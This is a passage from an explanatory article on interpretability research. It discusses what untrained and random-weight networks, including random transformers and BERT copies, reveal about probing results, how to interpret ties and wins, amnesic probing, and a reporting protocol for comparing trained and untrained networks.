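The network turns a fixed set of random numbers into an image. To enlarge a small photograph, researchers adjust the weights until the network's output, when shrunk, matches the photograph. Many large images would match equally well, so the architecture strongly influences which one the network produces. The survey *Deep Learning for Image Super-resolution* (2019) reports that the result is about 1 decibel better than bicubic enlargement, a standard formula, and about 2 decibels worse than methods that learn from example images. An improvement of 1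 decibel means about 21% less squared error.

*Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) helps to explain why this works by showing that such networks fit a natural image much faster than they fit noise. Because the weights change in these experiments, the results are only indirect evidence about what a probe could read from a network with fixed random weights.

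Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings and linear readout of transformers, leaving the inner layers random. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for transformers with 1,024 dimensions.

| Task | Only the readout trained | Embeddings and readout trained | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 199 | 0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Find the value listed after a given marker | 17.7 | 100 | 100 |
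| Add two ten-digit numbers | 27.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Check whether parentheses balance | 92.3 | 100 | 92.3 |

Training only the readout is almost the same as fitting a linear probe to an untrained network, and such a probe would have missed most of what the random layers could do with suitable inputs. Zhong and Andreas found that the trained embeddings confined the activations to a small subspace in which the random layers already performed the right computation.

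This depended on having many dimensions. With only 16, the random transformer scored 1.3% on the remainder task, while a fully trained one scored 97.2%. Random layers were also bad at storing facts. On memorising arbitrary pairings, the random transformer scored 4.5% and the fully trained one 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with 512 dimensions predicted the next word only about as well as a fully trained one with 32.

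*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) leaves even the embeddings and readout random. It proves that a suitable prompt can make such a transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, which predicts a value by averaging known examples, with more weight on the most similar ones.

So a representation that scores the same as an untrained network may still be well organised and useful, as the random sentence encoders were. This does not make the untrained baseline unfair, because it is meant to separate what the architecture contributes from what the network learned.

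### Ties and wins

If a probe does equally well on a trained network and a random one, that does not show that the trained network lacks the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 500 sentences to probe BERT and 100 random copies of it for parts of speech. The probes did significantly better on BERT only in its middle layers. BERT's other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

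Probes can also reach the same score on two networks in different ways. This may have happened when probes predicted parts of speech from ELMo's second layer and from the untrained LSTM.

To claim that training added practically nothing, researchers need a confidence interval for the gain, because a difference that is not statistically significant could still be large. If the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.03, they can reasonably rule out a gain above 0.03 for that probe and those labels.

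A win shows that training made the concept easier to decode, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues describe a test called amnesic probing, which removes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction,

*h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*,

and measures whether the network's behaviour changes. A change is evidence of use, unless the removal also damaged other information. No change is weaker evidence, because the network may have a second copy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which a network copies a yes-or-no input to two units and answers "yes" if either is on. Switching off one unit never changes the answer. Switching it on when the input is "no" does change the answer, which reveals that the network uses it.

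### A reporting protocol

Barez and colleagues list six standards for probing studies, including control tasks, simple probes, tests of causal use and repetition with different random seeds. Comparison with an untrained network is not among the six, though elsewhere their survey recommends comparing with random representations.

Researchers who compare trained and untrained networks should report how they drew the random weights, how many networks they tested and how much the scores varied. They should also report the range of penalties, the number of labels and the raw scores. The table lists a suggested comparison for each claim and what researchers can say after running it, where δ is the largest gain within the confidence interval.

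| Claim | Comparison | Wording if the result is clearly better | Wording if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | Guessing and random labels | "A linear probe can decode the concept from this layer." | "This probe could not decode the concept with this many labels." |
| The layer makes it easier to decode | The same probe on the input, with equal width | "The concept is easier to decode from the layer than from the input." | "The probe may be using what is already readable in the input." |
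| Training helped | At least 20 freshly initialised networks | "Training made the concept easier to decode with this probe." | "Any gain from training is probably below δ for this probe." |
| The pattern of the trained weights matters | Resampled or shuffled networks | "The size of the weights does not explain the whole score." | "The size of the weights may explain any gain from training." |
| The layers above the embeddings helped | Random layers on trained embeddings | "The trained layers add to what random layers get from the embeddings." | "The embeddings may account for the score." |
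| Training on this particular task helped | Networks trained on other tasks or random labels | "This task made the concept easier to decode than the other training did." | "Other training may work just as well." |
| The network uses the concept | Interventions, with random directions as a control | "Changing this direction changes the output as predicted." | "This intervention found no evidence of use." |
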